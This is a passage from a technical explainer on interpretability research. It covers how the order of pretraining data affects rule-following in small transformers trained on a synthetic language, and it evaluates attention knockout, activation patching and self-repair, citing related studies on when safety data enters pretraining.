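Every sentence starts with "This person" and describes someone, such as a Bob who lives in Paris, speaks French, keeps a lizard as a pet and drinks tea. The grammar has nine features, including name, job, location, pet and music. Each feature has four possible values, such as Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana for the name, and two interchangeable preambles, such as "is named" and "is called". A sentence contains five features in any order. If no feature occurs twice, this allows about 495 million sentences. The features use only 54 different tokens.

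Five rules restrict which values may occur together:

| Rule | Condition | Target | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NAME = Alice | JOB = Builder | 10 |
| 2 | SPORT = Tennis | LOCATION = Sydney | 5 |
| 3 | PET = Rat | MUSIC = Rock | 7 |
| 4 | MUSIC = Pop | LOCATION = Chicago | 15 |
| 5 | PET = Crane | JOB = Doctor | 18 |

The examples in this section call the builder Alice, as this table does, although the paper often illustrates its rules with Bob the builder. When two rules require different values for the same feature, the higher-priority rule applies. Alice must therefore be a doctor if she has a pet crane, and a tennis player who likes pop must live in Chicago. A sentence that mentions Alice but no job breaks no rule.

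The features can come in any order, so the target precedes the condition in about half of the sentences that contain both. In "This person works as a builder and is named Alice", the causal mask keeps the model from using the name to predict the job, so it can only learn the reverse, that builders tend to be called Alice. In the other half, the name comes first, and the model can learn to look back from "works as a" to "Alice".

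Bruijns and colleagues sampled 400 sentences that trigger at least one rule and obey every rule they trigger, 400 neutral sentences that trigger no rule, and 400 that break a rule. They call the rule-breaking sentences "misaligned" and note that the word refers only to these rules, not to AI alignment in general.

### Two schedules for the same sentences

Pretraining lasted 800 epochs of 1,200 sentences each. In the balanced curriculum, 40 percent of the sentences in every epoch were rule-breaking. In the imbalanced curriculum, the share stayed at 5 percent for a short time and then rose steadily to 80 percent. Rule-abiding and neutral sentences made up the rest in equal parts. The researchers set the imbalanced schedule to average 40 percent as well, which implies that the opening plateau lasted roughly 50 epochs and that the share passed 40 percent about halfway through. A model therefore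 sees each rule-breaking sentence about 960 times on average under both curricula, which differ only in the timing.

Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 200 epochs on an equal mix of rule-abiding and neutral sentences. They repeated the whole process with 20 random seeds per curriculum.

These schedules determine how well the name predicts the job at each stage. If $w$ is the rule-breaking share, then $(1-w)/2$ of the sentences are rule-abiding. Neutral sentences don't matter here, because a sentence with both Alice and a job always triggers rule 1. Ignoring sentences in which several rules apply, the probability that Alice is a builder is

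$$P(\text{builder}\mid\text{Alice}) \approx \frac{(1-w)/2}{(1-w)/2 + w} = \frac{1-w}{1+w}.$$

| Rule-breaking share | Stage | Alice is a builder | Alice has each other job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Start of imbalanced pretraining | 90% | 3% |
| 40% | All of balanced pretraining | 43% | 19% |
| 60% | Imbalanced pretraining, around epoch 600 | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | End of imbalanced pretraining | 11% | 30% |
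| 0% | Fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |

At the start of the imbalanced curriculum, a model that attends to "Alice" can predict the job almost perfectly. In the balanced curriculum, the name raises the probability of "builder" from 25 percent to at most 43 percent. Towards the end of imbalanced pretraining, the name is informative again, but it now indicates that Alice is probably not a builder.

### Free generations and elicitation prompts

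Bruijns and colleagues measured rule-following in two ways. They had each model write 500 sentences from scratch (free generations), and they wrote 250 elicitation prompts, 50 per rule. Each prompt meets the condition of exactly one rule and ends where the target must come next, for example with "works as a". They kept every sentence containing one of these prompts out of the training data, so a model could not answer by completing a memorised sentence.

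They score both by P(Misaligned), the probability of a grammatical output that breaks a rule. On an elicitation prompt, a model that followed the grammar but gave equal probability to all four values the grammar permits would score 0.75, since three of them break the rule.

Free generations mostly followed the current training mixture. P(Misaligned) stayed near 0.4 under the balanced curriculum and climbed throughout the imbalanced one. After fine-tuning, it was close to zero for both, with a negligible difference. Training loss during fine-tuning also looked similar for the two curricula.

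On elicitation prompts, the two groups of models had similar scores at the end of pretraining, but after fine-tuning, those from the balanced curriculum gave significantly more probability to rule-breaking answers. The two earlier measures had not shown this difference.

The two tests probably disagree because free generation gives a model fewer chances to fail. Half of the fine-tuning sentences trigger no rule. If a model writes similar sentences and breaks a rule in 4 percent of the cases where one applies, only about 2 percent of its sentences, or 10 out of 500, will break a rule. A model may also obey the rules only because it reproduces parts of sentences it has seen hundreds of times. Elicitation prompts avoid both problems, and they measure the probability of each answer directly. However, they never trigger two rules at once, so they don't test whether the models learned which rule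 takes priority.

The similar scores at the end of pretraining are also surprising, because a model that matched the latest training mixture would break the rule about Alice 57 percent of the time under the balanced curriculum and 89 percent under the imbalanced one. The imbalanced models therefore seem to have kept part of what they learned early, even though their free generations followed the newer data.

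Three further curricula help separate the effect of the data's order from that of its amount. One reversed the imbalanced schedule, lowering the share of rule-breaking data from 80 to 5 percent, and the other two held it at 5 or 80 percent throughout. After fine-tuning, the imbalanced curriculum did about as well as the constant 5 percent curriculum, although it contained eight times as much rule-breaking data. The reversed curriculum did as badly as the constant 80 percent one.

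Both curricula that started at 5 percent ended well and both that started at 80 percent ended badly, regardless of the share at the end of pretraining, so the benefit comes from starting with mostly rule-abiding data. The reversed models followed the rules better than the imbalanced ones just before fine-tuning, but worse afterwards. The name "imbalanced" is a little misleading, because the reversed schedule is just as uneven.

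The advantage also held in a larger version of the task, with 15 values per feature, up to 40 randomly drawn rules and more training sentences. The researchers drew new rules for each run, so the result is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of the original five.

### Training order in larger models

Two 2026 studies of larger models also found that the order of pretraining data matters, but they disagree about which order is best. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on different kinds of text, using 500 million tokens for each copy. All the copies then received identical fine-tuning, which included training to refuse harmful requests, and afterward they behaved almost identically. Further training on preferences between answers, which came from AI feedback, made them refuse less,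 although it did not target refusal. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished pretraining on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had finished on text about safety.

Lu and colleagues also trained two models on the same safety and web texts in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, refusal fell by about 21 points when the safety text came last and by 36 points when it came first. In the synthetic language, rule-abiding data had to come first, which looks like the opposite result, but Bruijns and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning could establish a behaviour, while Lu and colleagues tested how well an established behaviour survived later training for another purpose. The protection in Lu and colleagues' study also shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the same amount of safety text followed a much longer pretraining,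 whereas the synthetic-language curriculum covered all of pretraining.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the imbalanced schedule. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with only harmless text and adding harmful material, rewritten with warnings and refusals, after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, introducing the rewritten material at 20 or 60 percent gave the safest models both before and after instruction tuning. Before instruction tuning, a model trained only on harmless text was the least safe. With a decoding method that avoids continuations the model marks as harmful, introducing the material from the start worked best.

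Starting later also reduces the total amount of safety material, so Sam and colleagues cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount as cleanly as the synthetic experiment does. Their added text also explained harmful content, while the rule-breaking sentences contradict the rules. These studies make it plausible that the order of training data affects large models too, but they don't support a general rule that clean data should come first. Neither study examined attention to a condition.

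Lu and colleagues provide a second case in which models with matching behaviour responded differently to the same further training. An evaluation that measures only behaviour just before fine-tuning could miss these differences, which is one reason to look inside the models.

### The attention profile

To find out where the fine-tuned models attend to the condition, Bruijns and colleagues recorded the attention weight from the last token of each elicitation prompt to its condition token in all four layers. Attention to the condition was greatest in the early layers under both curricula, but in layer 1 it was significantly greater in models trained on the imbalanced curriculum.

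The layer-1 result is the easiest to interpret, because weight on "Alice" there means the final position takes information from the name itself. By layer 4, information about the name may already have reached the final position, so the name could strongly influence that position even if attention to "Alice" is low in that layer.

The profile gives one attention value per layer, although each layer has four heads. It therefore does not show whether the imbalanced models have one head that attends very strongly to the condition or several that each attend a little more. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to remove or monitor the link, because a single head is easier to target.

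The profile also has no neutral comparison. It measures attention to "Alice" when a rule applies, but not attention to "Charlie" in the same place, so part of the measured weight may be what any name would receive. This matters less when comparing curricula, because both groups of models saw the same prompts. But one group might attend more to names in general, and the profile would look the same as if that group attended more to the names that trigger rules.

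The greater attention in layer 1 goes together with better rule-following, but this comparison covers only two curricula, which could differ in many other ways. Blocking the attention link gives more direct evidence. Doing so in early layers made the models break more rules, and the effect in layer 1 was larger after the imbalanced curriculum.

### When the link develops

Bruijns and colleagues repeated the measurement on checkpoints saved every 40 epochs. Under the imbalanced curriculum, attention to the condition in layer 1 emerged earlier in pretraining and was still high when fine-tuning began.

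The models therefore already had the link before fine-tuning, unlike a model that first encounters a rule during fine-tuning. Their pretraining data contained both sentences that followed the rules and sentences that broke them. Fine-tuning changed how often the models followed rules whose conditions they could already detect. For Alice, it had to raise the probability of "builder" to nearly 1, and it could do this by changing how the network processed the name after detecting it.

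The earlier table suggests why the link persists while most examples break the rules. Attention to "Alice" is useful whenever the name changes the probabilities of the jobs, even if it makes "builder" less likely. Under the imbalanced curriculum, this is true for nearly all of pretraining, except when the rule-breaking share is close to 60 percent. The table also suggests why the link starts early, because attention to a name helps much more when the name predicts the job with 90 percent certainty than when it raises the job's probability to 43 percent.

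Bruijns and colleagues propose an explanation based on the order in which layers settle. At each checkpoint, they compared each layer's learned query, key and value matrices with their final versions. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction. Under both curricula, layer 1 approached its final state earlier than the other layers. If layer 1 is most open to change early in training, the data shown then should influence it most. The imbalanced curriculum starts with mostly rule-abiding sentences, so the link to the condition would form in layer 1. Under the balanced curriculum, the weaker signal would spread over more layers.

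Other researchers have found that early layers settle first in larger networks. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) cites such results for image classifiers and for Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints. Using a different method, it found that the first two layers reached their final state during the last third of training and that no other layer did so before the end. *Layer by Layer* (2025) also examined Pythia and found that the earliest layers changed very little after an initial phase, while the middle layers changed most. These studies measured the layers' output vectors, whereas Bruijns and colleagues compared the weights.

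The timing explanation fits these results, but the similarity measure alone is weak support for it. A layer that moves only a short distance from its random starting values will resemble its final version throughout training, even if it learns at the same time as the others. Layer 1 also settled first under both curricula, so its early settling can explain the difference between them only in combination with the order of the data. A more direct test would freeze layer 1 at different epochs and check whether the imbalanced curriculum's advantage disappears.

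Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also found a link between uneven data and the formation of attention patterns. They trained models on synthetic biographies, and performance plateaued before the models learned precise facts about individuals. During this plateau, the models formed the attention circuits they later used for recall. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The mechanisms may be different, since the biographies varied how often each person appeared, whereas the synthetic language varies the share of rule-breaking sentences over time. Still, in both cases an uneven mixture gives the model a clearer signal about some associations early in training, which may be what it needs to start attending to the right token.

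### Could one layer be enough?

The synthetic language makes it unusually easy for a model to read a condition in layer 1. Every value is one token and belongs to only one feature, so the embedding of "Alice" is enough to establish that NAME = Alice. Similarly, one token at the end of the prompt, such as "works as a", identifies the feature the model has to predict. A head can match these two tokens and move the name to the final position in one step. One would therefore expect early attention in this task, whatever the curriculum.

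The rule about Alice has the form of the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found in models with one attention layer and no feed-forward network. As described earlier, heads in such models can also make a word more likely in the wrong context, such as "builder" after "lives in". The models here have feed-forward networks, which can correct this. After the first attention step, the vector at the final position contains information about both "Alice" and "works as a", so the feed-forward network in the same layer can make "builder" more likely only when both are present.

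Even the priorities don't require a second attention step, because the stronger contribution outweighs the weaker one without the model explicitly comparing the two rules. Suppose "Alice" adds 4 to the logit of "builder", "Crane" adds 8 to the logit of "doctor", and all jobs are otherwise equal. If only Alice is in the sentence, "builder" is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as any other job. If both are there, "doctor" is about 55 times as likely as "builder".

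Bruijns and colleagues trained models with 1, 4 and 8 layers, using ten seeds for each setting, and also varied the learning rate and batch size. Across this range, models from the imbalanced curriculum followed the rules better after fine-tuning. The five rules are evidently less demanding than the team's other task, in which a model must infer from examples whether to copy the first or last symbol of a string. A one-layer network could not solve that task.

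The one-layer result complicates the explanation of the curriculum effect. A one-layer model has to read every condition in layer 1, so the balanced curriculum cannot spread this work over several layers. If the imbalanced curriculum still leads to better rule-following, at least part of the difference must have another cause. For example, the head might attend more strongly to the condition, or the network might convert the name into the target more reliably. The concentration of attention in layer 1 may still contribute in deeper models, or it may be another effect of the same early training.

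Depth also matters for comparisons with large models. The first quarter of an eight-layer network contains two layers instead of one. If the link forms wherever the condition first becomes readable, it should stay in layer 1 however many layers the model has. If it forms at a certain relative depth, it should extend into layer 2 or move there. The sweep results don't distinguish between these possibilities, because the researchers reported only P(Misaligned) at each depth, not attention profiles.

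A language with ambiguous words would also separate them. If "Paris" could name a person or a city, and a rule applied only to people named Paris, the final position could not read the complete condition before layer 2.

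## Testing the attention link by blocking and patching

To test whether the five-rule models use their attention to the condition, researchers have to change it. Blocking removes the attention link from the final position to the condition token, to see whether the model then breaks the rule more often. Patching takes an attention block's output on a prompt that triggers a rule and inserts it into a run on a prompt that doesn't, to see whether the model then predicts the rule's target. In the examples below, Bob is again the builder and Charlie is a name without a rule.

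### Blocking one link

In a chosen layer $L$, Bruijns and colleagues set the attention weight from the final position $T$ to the condition token $c$ to zero and rescale the other weights so that they sum to 1 again:

$$\tilde\alpha_{T,j}^{L} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j=c,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha_{T,j}^{L}}{\sum_{k\neq c}\alpha_{T,k}^{L}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the final position gives three tokens attention weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the second token is the condition. Setting the condition's weight to 0 leaves a sum of 0.75. Dividing each weight by 0.75 gives new weights of 0.80, 0 and 0.20.

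Setting the condition token's score to minus infinity before the softmax has exactly the same effect. The weights in the example could come from scores whose exponentials are 12, 5 and 3, which sum to 20. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the 5 becomes 0, the sum falls to 15, and the softmax gives weights of 12/15 = 0.80, 0 and 3/15 = 0.20. Geva and colleagues introduced this form of blocking as "attention knockout". The causal mask hides later tokens in the same way.

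The printed formula indexes the layer but not the head. Geva and colleagues state that their knockout applies to every head in the layer. Bruijns and colleagues probably did the same, since any head left unblocked could still carry the name to the final position. If so, their results, like the attention profile, concern whole layers rather than single heads.

The rescaling means that blocking does more than delete the condition's contribution. Let $v_c$ be the vector that a head passes on from the condition token, after multiplication by the output matrix, and let $\bar v$ be the average of the vectors from all other tokens, weighted by their attention. The head's normal output is $\alpha_c v_c + (1-\alpha_c)\bar v$. After blocking it is just $\bar v$, so the output changes by

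$$-\alpha_c\,(v_c-\bar v).$$

Blocking a condition token with a large attention weight therefore has no effect if its vector equals the average of the other tokens' vectors. The formula also shows that blocking replaces the condition's vector with $\bar v$, which may not be neutral. The invented head from the first section gave "Bob" a weight of 0.730 and multiplied the odds of "builder" against "doctor" by about 15. Deleting only Bob's contribution would leave the head almost neutral, with a factor of 0.82. Blocking also makes the other weights 3.7 times as large, and because those tokens slightly favour "doctor", the factor falls to 0.48. The model would then favour the wrong job, partly because of the rescaling.

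This side effect is greatest when the condition token is an attention sink. If the first token has an attention weight of 0.80, blocking it makes every other weight five times as large. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position substantially lowered the probability of the right answer, whichever token was there. The probability fell by up to 60 percent when they blocked all tokens of a question's subject, but by no more than 40 percent when they left the first position open. Every sentence in the synthetic language begins with "This person", which avoids this problem because the condition never comes first.

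Blocking can also work in layers without a softmax. Mamba models, which carry information forward through a running state, have an implicit table of how strongly each token influences each later one. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) sets one entry of this table to zero without rescaling the rest. A similar method may work in the hybrid models described earlier, where most layers yield no attention weights to record.

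### What blocking does in the five-rule models

Bruijns and colleagues blocked the link in one layer at a time in the fine-tuned models and measured P(Misaligned) on the elicitation prompts. Under both curricula, blocking it in an early layer made rule-breaking completions more likely. The effect was largest in layer 1 and shrank progressively in later layers. The layer 1 effect was substantially larger after the imbalanced curriculum and appeared earlier in pretraining, as the attention had.

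Blocking left the probability of an ungrammatical completion close to zero for every layer. After "works as a", the models still predicted a job, though more often the wrong one. So blocking had not simply damaged the models' ability to produce well-formed sentences.

The result of blocking attention to "Bob" does not rule out that blocking any informative token would have disturbed the choice of job. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) points out that a knockout changes the computation instead of the input, and therefore needs controls that block other links in the same layers. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared several links in two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In one of them, π0.5, blocking the image while the model generated its actions lowered the success rate by an average of 95.9 percentage points, while blocking the instruction lowered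 it by only 1.3. A similar control for the five-rule models would block attention to the person's drink or pet in a prompt where only the name matters. If P(Misaligned) stayed low, the damage from blocking "Bob" would have to come from the loss of the name.

### Patching the attention output

Activation patching copies an internal value from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Patching from "The Louvre is in" to "The Colosseum is in" can reveal where a model processes the landmark, but not where it recognises that the text is in English, because both prompts are in English. Patching also tends to keep the model closer to states that occur in normal use than deleting a value does.

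Bruijns and colleagues start with an elicitation prompt such as "This person is named Bob and works as a". For the destination, they replace the condition token with another value, so that the rule no longer applies: "This person is named Charlie and works as a". They save the output $a$ of the attention block in layer $L$ at the final position of the source, and write it over the corresponding output in the destination:

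$$\tilde a_{\text{destination}}^{L}[T] = a_{\text{source}}^{L}[T].$$

This vector is the sum over all heads and all attended tokens. The rest of the destination run proceeds normally, and the researchers measure the probability of the source's target, which is "builder" in this example.

Patching an early layer raised this probability substantially under both curricula, while patching later layers had smaller effects. The effect in layer 1 was again significantly larger after the imbalanced curriculum and developed earlier in training. Patching did not make ungrammatical completions more likely either.

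### Does the patch contain only the condition?

Bruijns and colleagues caution that the patch "does not isolate condition information alone". The copied vector does contain information from every token the final position attends to. But the patch can only have an effect where the new vector differs from the old one, and in layer 1 every difference comes from the condition token.

Attention in layer 1 works on the embeddings. The two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in one of them, so the final position has the same query in both, and every other token has the same key and value. Only the key and value of the name differ. The weights on the other tokens may be larger or smaller in total, but they keep the same proportions, so their average $\bar v$ is also the same. If $\alpha_B$ and $v_B$ belong to "Bob" and $\alpha_C$ and $v_C$ to "Charlie", the patch changes one head's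 output by

$$\alpha_B\,(v_B-\bar v)\;-\;\alpha_C\,(v_C-\bar v).$$

The first term is exactly what blocking "Bob" removes from the source run. Subtracting the second removes what "Charlie" contributed to the destination run. In layer 1, blocking and patching therefore test the same link, either by removing the contribution of "Bob" or by putting it in place of the contribution of "Charlie". The caution still applies, though less strongly, because the patch transfers everything the head takes from the name, including any chance associations between Bob and other jobs in the 1,200 training sentences.

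After attention in layer 1, the residual stream at the final position is the sum of the embedding of "works as a", which both prompts share, and the attention output. Once the patch replaces that output, the final position leaves layer 1 with the same vector as in the Bob prompt. Its later computation can differ only because attention in layers 2 to 4 reads from "Charlie" or from tokens that have attended to "Charlie". In a one-layer model, the patch would test nothing, because it would reproduce the prediction for Bob exactly, whatever the model had learned. In the four-layer models, if the patch moves the prediction only part of the way to the prediction for Bob, the remaining gap shows how much later layers take from other positions.

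The argument fails from layer 2 on. By then, "and" may have attended to the name, so its key and value can differ between the two prompts. The stream at the final position also differs, and so does the query computed from it. All these differences originate in the name, the only part of the prompts that differs, but the layer does not have to get them directly from the name. It could get them from "and" or from the final position's own stream, where the feed-forward network in layer 1 may already have turned "Bob" into "builder".

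Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer converts the combination into "Prize". Patching only the neuron's value from the correct prompt into a prompt of random words restores the answer. That value already depends on what the head copied, so the result does not show that the head is unimportant.

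Patching a whole residual stream makes this problem worse than patching one attention block, because the stream contains the results of all earlier layers. To tell these results apart, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. They paired source and destination inputs with different pictures and questions, chosen so that each kind of information a patch could carry led to a different letter. Patching the stream at the final position had almost no effect up to layer 20. In layers 23 to 29, it made the model give the letter at the source's location in the destination's picture, so the patch had carried a location. From layer 30 on, the model repeated the source's letter, so the patch had carried a finished answer.

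A researcher could run a similar test with the synthetic language by saving the attention output from "This person is named Bob and lives in" and inserting it into the prompt about Charlie's job. If "builder" became more likely, the saved output would contain the name or something derived from it, regardless of what the model had to predict. If not, the layer probably moves the name only when the model has to predict a job.

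### Comparing the two curricula

Both tests had larger effects in layer 1 after the imbalanced curriculum than after the balanced one. Part of this difference may arise because models from the balanced curriculum followed the rules less reliably before any intervention, which left less room for change.

Suppose an imbalanced model gives "builder" a probability of 0.95 after "Bob" and a balanced one gives it 0.80, while both give it 0.25 after a neutral name. If blocking removed all information about the name and both models fell back to 0.25, P(Misaligned) would rise by 0.70 in the first and 0.55 in the second. A patch that transferred all the information would raise the probability of "builder" by the same amounts. The imbalanced model would seem to depend more on layer 1, even though both models depended on it completely.

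Dividing each change by the largest possible change would solve this problem. Bruijns and colleagues use such a measure for their other task, where 0 means that a patch recovered nothing and 1 means that it recovered everything, but they report the rule experiments as plain probabilities. The attention weights in layer 1 were also higher after the imbalanced curriculum. This is independent evidence for a real difference, because attention weights do not depend on how often a model answers correctly.

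### Necessary and sufficient

Bruijns and colleagues conclude from the two tests that the condition information in early layers is "not just necessary, but sufficient". Here, the link in a layer is necessary if the model follows the rule less well when only that link is blocked. The attention output of a layer is sufficient if inserting it makes the model predict the target even though the rest of the prompt does not call for that target. Both are matters of degree and hold only for the prompts the researchers tested.

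The patched run still uses the feed-forward networks, the later layers and the output matrix, any of which may convert the name into the job, so "sufficient" here does not mean that layer 1 could follow the rule by itself. Neither test shows where this conversion takes place.

Neither property implies the other. The table shows the results the tests would give for four imaginary versions of a four-layer model, each of which follows the rule perfectly on ordinary prompts.

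| How the name reaches the final position | Block layer 1 | Block layer 3 | Block all layers | Patch layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, in layer 1 only | Rule fails | No effect | Rule fails | Predicts "builder" |
| Directly, in layers 1 and 3, and either is enough | No effect | No effect | Rule fails | Predicts "builder" |
| Directly, in layers 1 and 3, and the model needs both | Rule fails | Rule fails | Rule fails | No effect |
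| Through "and", which attends to "Bob" in layer 1 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the second and third cases to OR and AND gates. When either of two components is enough, removing one changes nothing, but inserting one produces the behavior. When the model needs both, removing one disrupts the behavior, but inserting only one doesn't produce it. The five-rule models responded to both tests in layer 1, as in the first row, but real models can mix these patterns.

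Bruijns and colleagues found a case like the second row in their string-copying task. After the imbalanced curriculum, removing the second layer's attention left accuracy on copying the last symbol at 99.1 percent, so that attention block was not necessary. Yet restoring what the block receives from the other positions was enough to recover the task completely.

Gandikota and colleagues applied both tests to the same heads, which makes their evidence unusually complete. In their picture task, the model finds the right panel at the word for the shape, such as "star", and 16 heads later carry the panel's location to the final position. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention from the final position to the text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 99.8 percent when they blocked the same number of random heads in the same layers. They then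 gave only these 16 heads a different location, taken from another run, and the answer changed to match it in 89.0 percent of cases. The five-rule experiments have no comparison with random heads, and they replace a whole attention block, whereas Gandikota and colleagues replaced what particular heads received from one token.

### Information that takes another route

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. Cutting the direct link, even in all layers, changes nothing when the name arrives through "and". Gandikota and colleagues observed this kind of indirect route on a small scale. The answer changed in 47.3 percent of cases when their 16 heads could take the new location only from the word for the shape, and in 9.9 percent when they could take it only from the question mark that follows. The second result shows that some of the information had already spread to the next token.

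To close these detours, a researcher would also have to stop the tokens between the condition and the final position from attending to the condition. Blocking all of them in every layer effectively deletes the condition from the prompt, so the rule will fail in any model that has learned it, whichever route the model uses. The useful experiments block only some of the links, leaving open just the direct link, for example, or just the link through one chosen token.

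Blocking the direct link in layer 1 made the five-rule models break more rules, so an indirect route cannot be the only one. But an indirect route could explain why the models still followed some rules.

### One layer, a window or all layers

A later layer may also attend to the condition again. If layer 2 can still take in "Bob" when layer 1 is blocked, the test underestimates how much the model normally relies on layer 1. Researchers who study larger models therefore often block several neighbouring layers at once. Geva and colleagues blocked 9 layers at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 and 5 at a time in the 28-layer GPT-J. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the words that express what a question asks about its subject had a substantial effect across nine layers but no significant effect in single layers.

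Wider windows are less precise, because an effect could come from any layer inside them. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) compared windows of 1 to 11 layers in models that process sound and video. With 1 or 3 layers, the effects were small and noisy because information easily got around the block. With 11, the drop spread over so many layers that it was no longer possible to see where the model stopped relying on the link. The study used 7. Endy and colleagues recommend narrower windows for smaller models, since their own 9-layer window covered 37.5 percent of the layers in their smallest models.

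Blocking the direct link in all layers tests whether the model needs it, but doesn't show which layers matter. Shi and colleagues do this first and then go through the layers to locate the effect. The two steps gave consistent results for π0.5's image input but not for its text input. On a set of ten robot tasks, the success rate fell from 93.5 percent to 0 when the image was blocked in all layers, and to 4 percent when it was blocked only in the most vulnerable region. Blocking all text in every layer lowered success to 39 percent, while blocking it layer by layer had almost no effect anywhere.

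Most of this loss probably came from blocking the start marker and the final line break along with the instruction, possibly because the start marker serves as an attention sink. Blocking only the instruction caused very little loss, which suggests that a dependence on the instruction across many layers doesn't explain the result. A block in all layers adds up the side effects of every layer, so it needs a control even more than a block in one layer does.

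Bruijns and colleagues blocked only one layer at a time, so their results leave two explanations for the smaller effect in layer 1 after the balanced curriculum. The balanced models may depend on the direct link just as much in total but spread this dependence over several layers, as the researchers believe. Or they may depend on it less and therefore follow the rules less well. Blocking all four layers at once would distinguish between these explanations. Blocking a window of layers makes little sense in such a small model, but a researcher could test all 15 combinations of one or more layers.

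### Self-repair

Even when no other layer attends to the condition again, later components can make up for part of the damage, an effect researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for unrelated prompts and measured how strongly each later layer then supported the original answer. In their examples, an attention layer shortly after the altered one contributed much more than before, and late feed-forward networks that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less.

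The best-known case concerns GPT-2 small and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads help to copy "Mary" to the end. According to Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and removing all three heads reduces that lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing only the three main heads would therefore make them seem unimportant.

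Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing the change in a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in the logit itself. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose after they removed a helpful head.

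Self-repair comes partly from the normalisation step before the output, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logit grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 12, the missing head contributed 0.5, and the rest grows by 2 percent. The new logit is 11.5 × 1.02 = 11.73, so the model recovers almost half of the loss even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair.

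Researchers disagree about the rest. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups, heads that do little until the main ones are missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account, some components always oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength, and when the signal disappears, so does the opposition. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main signal in four models that judged statements true or false, from its normal value of 1 through 0 to a complete reversal at −1. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line,

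$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

for 68 of the 81 components they tested, and 52 of those had a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Lines they had fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at others. In this experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation.

This account fits an older result from *Copy Suppression (2023)*, which attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in the Mary and John task to two heads that normally suppress the correct name. The two descriptions may also be more similar than they sound. If a component has an own contribution of 2 and a slope of −2, it contributes 2 − 2 = 0 while the signal is intact and 2 when the signal is gone, so on ordinary prompts it would look like a dormant backup. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose components based on the words those components promote or suppress, so the share that follows the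 line may be different in a model as a whole.

Both accounts imply that the effect of a single block tends to understate what the link normally contributes. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, two interventions on the same link can also remove different amounts of signal. Blocking replaces Bob's vector with the average of the other tokens, which may be far from neutral. Patching the attention output from a Charlie prompt into a Bob prompt would instead supply what the model normally receives for a name without a rule, so it is a useful check on any result from blocking.

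Nobody has measured self-repair in the five-rule models. Bruijns and colleagues trained them with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and may encourage redundancy. However, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. If self-repair does occur in the five-rule models, it should hide the importance of layer 1 the most, because three later layers can compensate for a block there, whereas only layer 4's feed-forward network and the final normalisation remain after a block in layer 4. But layer 1 showed the largest effect, so self-repair is unlikely to have produced the ranking of the layers.

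Compensation could have contributed to the difference between the curricula, since the balanced models may be better at it. Gong and colleagues' method could test this. They measure how much a component matters with the main components in place, then again without them, and look for components whose importance grows. In the five-rule models, this would mean blocking "Bob" in layer 2 twice, once with layer 1 intact and once with layer 1 blocked. If the block in layer 2 did far more damage the second time, and mainly in the balanced models, their weaker response to a block in layer 1 would be partly due to a backup in layer 2.

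## When two rules share one route through attention

In the synthetic language, each of the five rules has its own condition token, so a model can learn the rules more or less separately. For a second task, Bruijns and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules that apply to the same kind of prompt but give different answers. They then fine-tuned the models to change their behaviour under only one of the rules. This was harder when a single attention block handled both rules.

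### Copying the first or the last symbol

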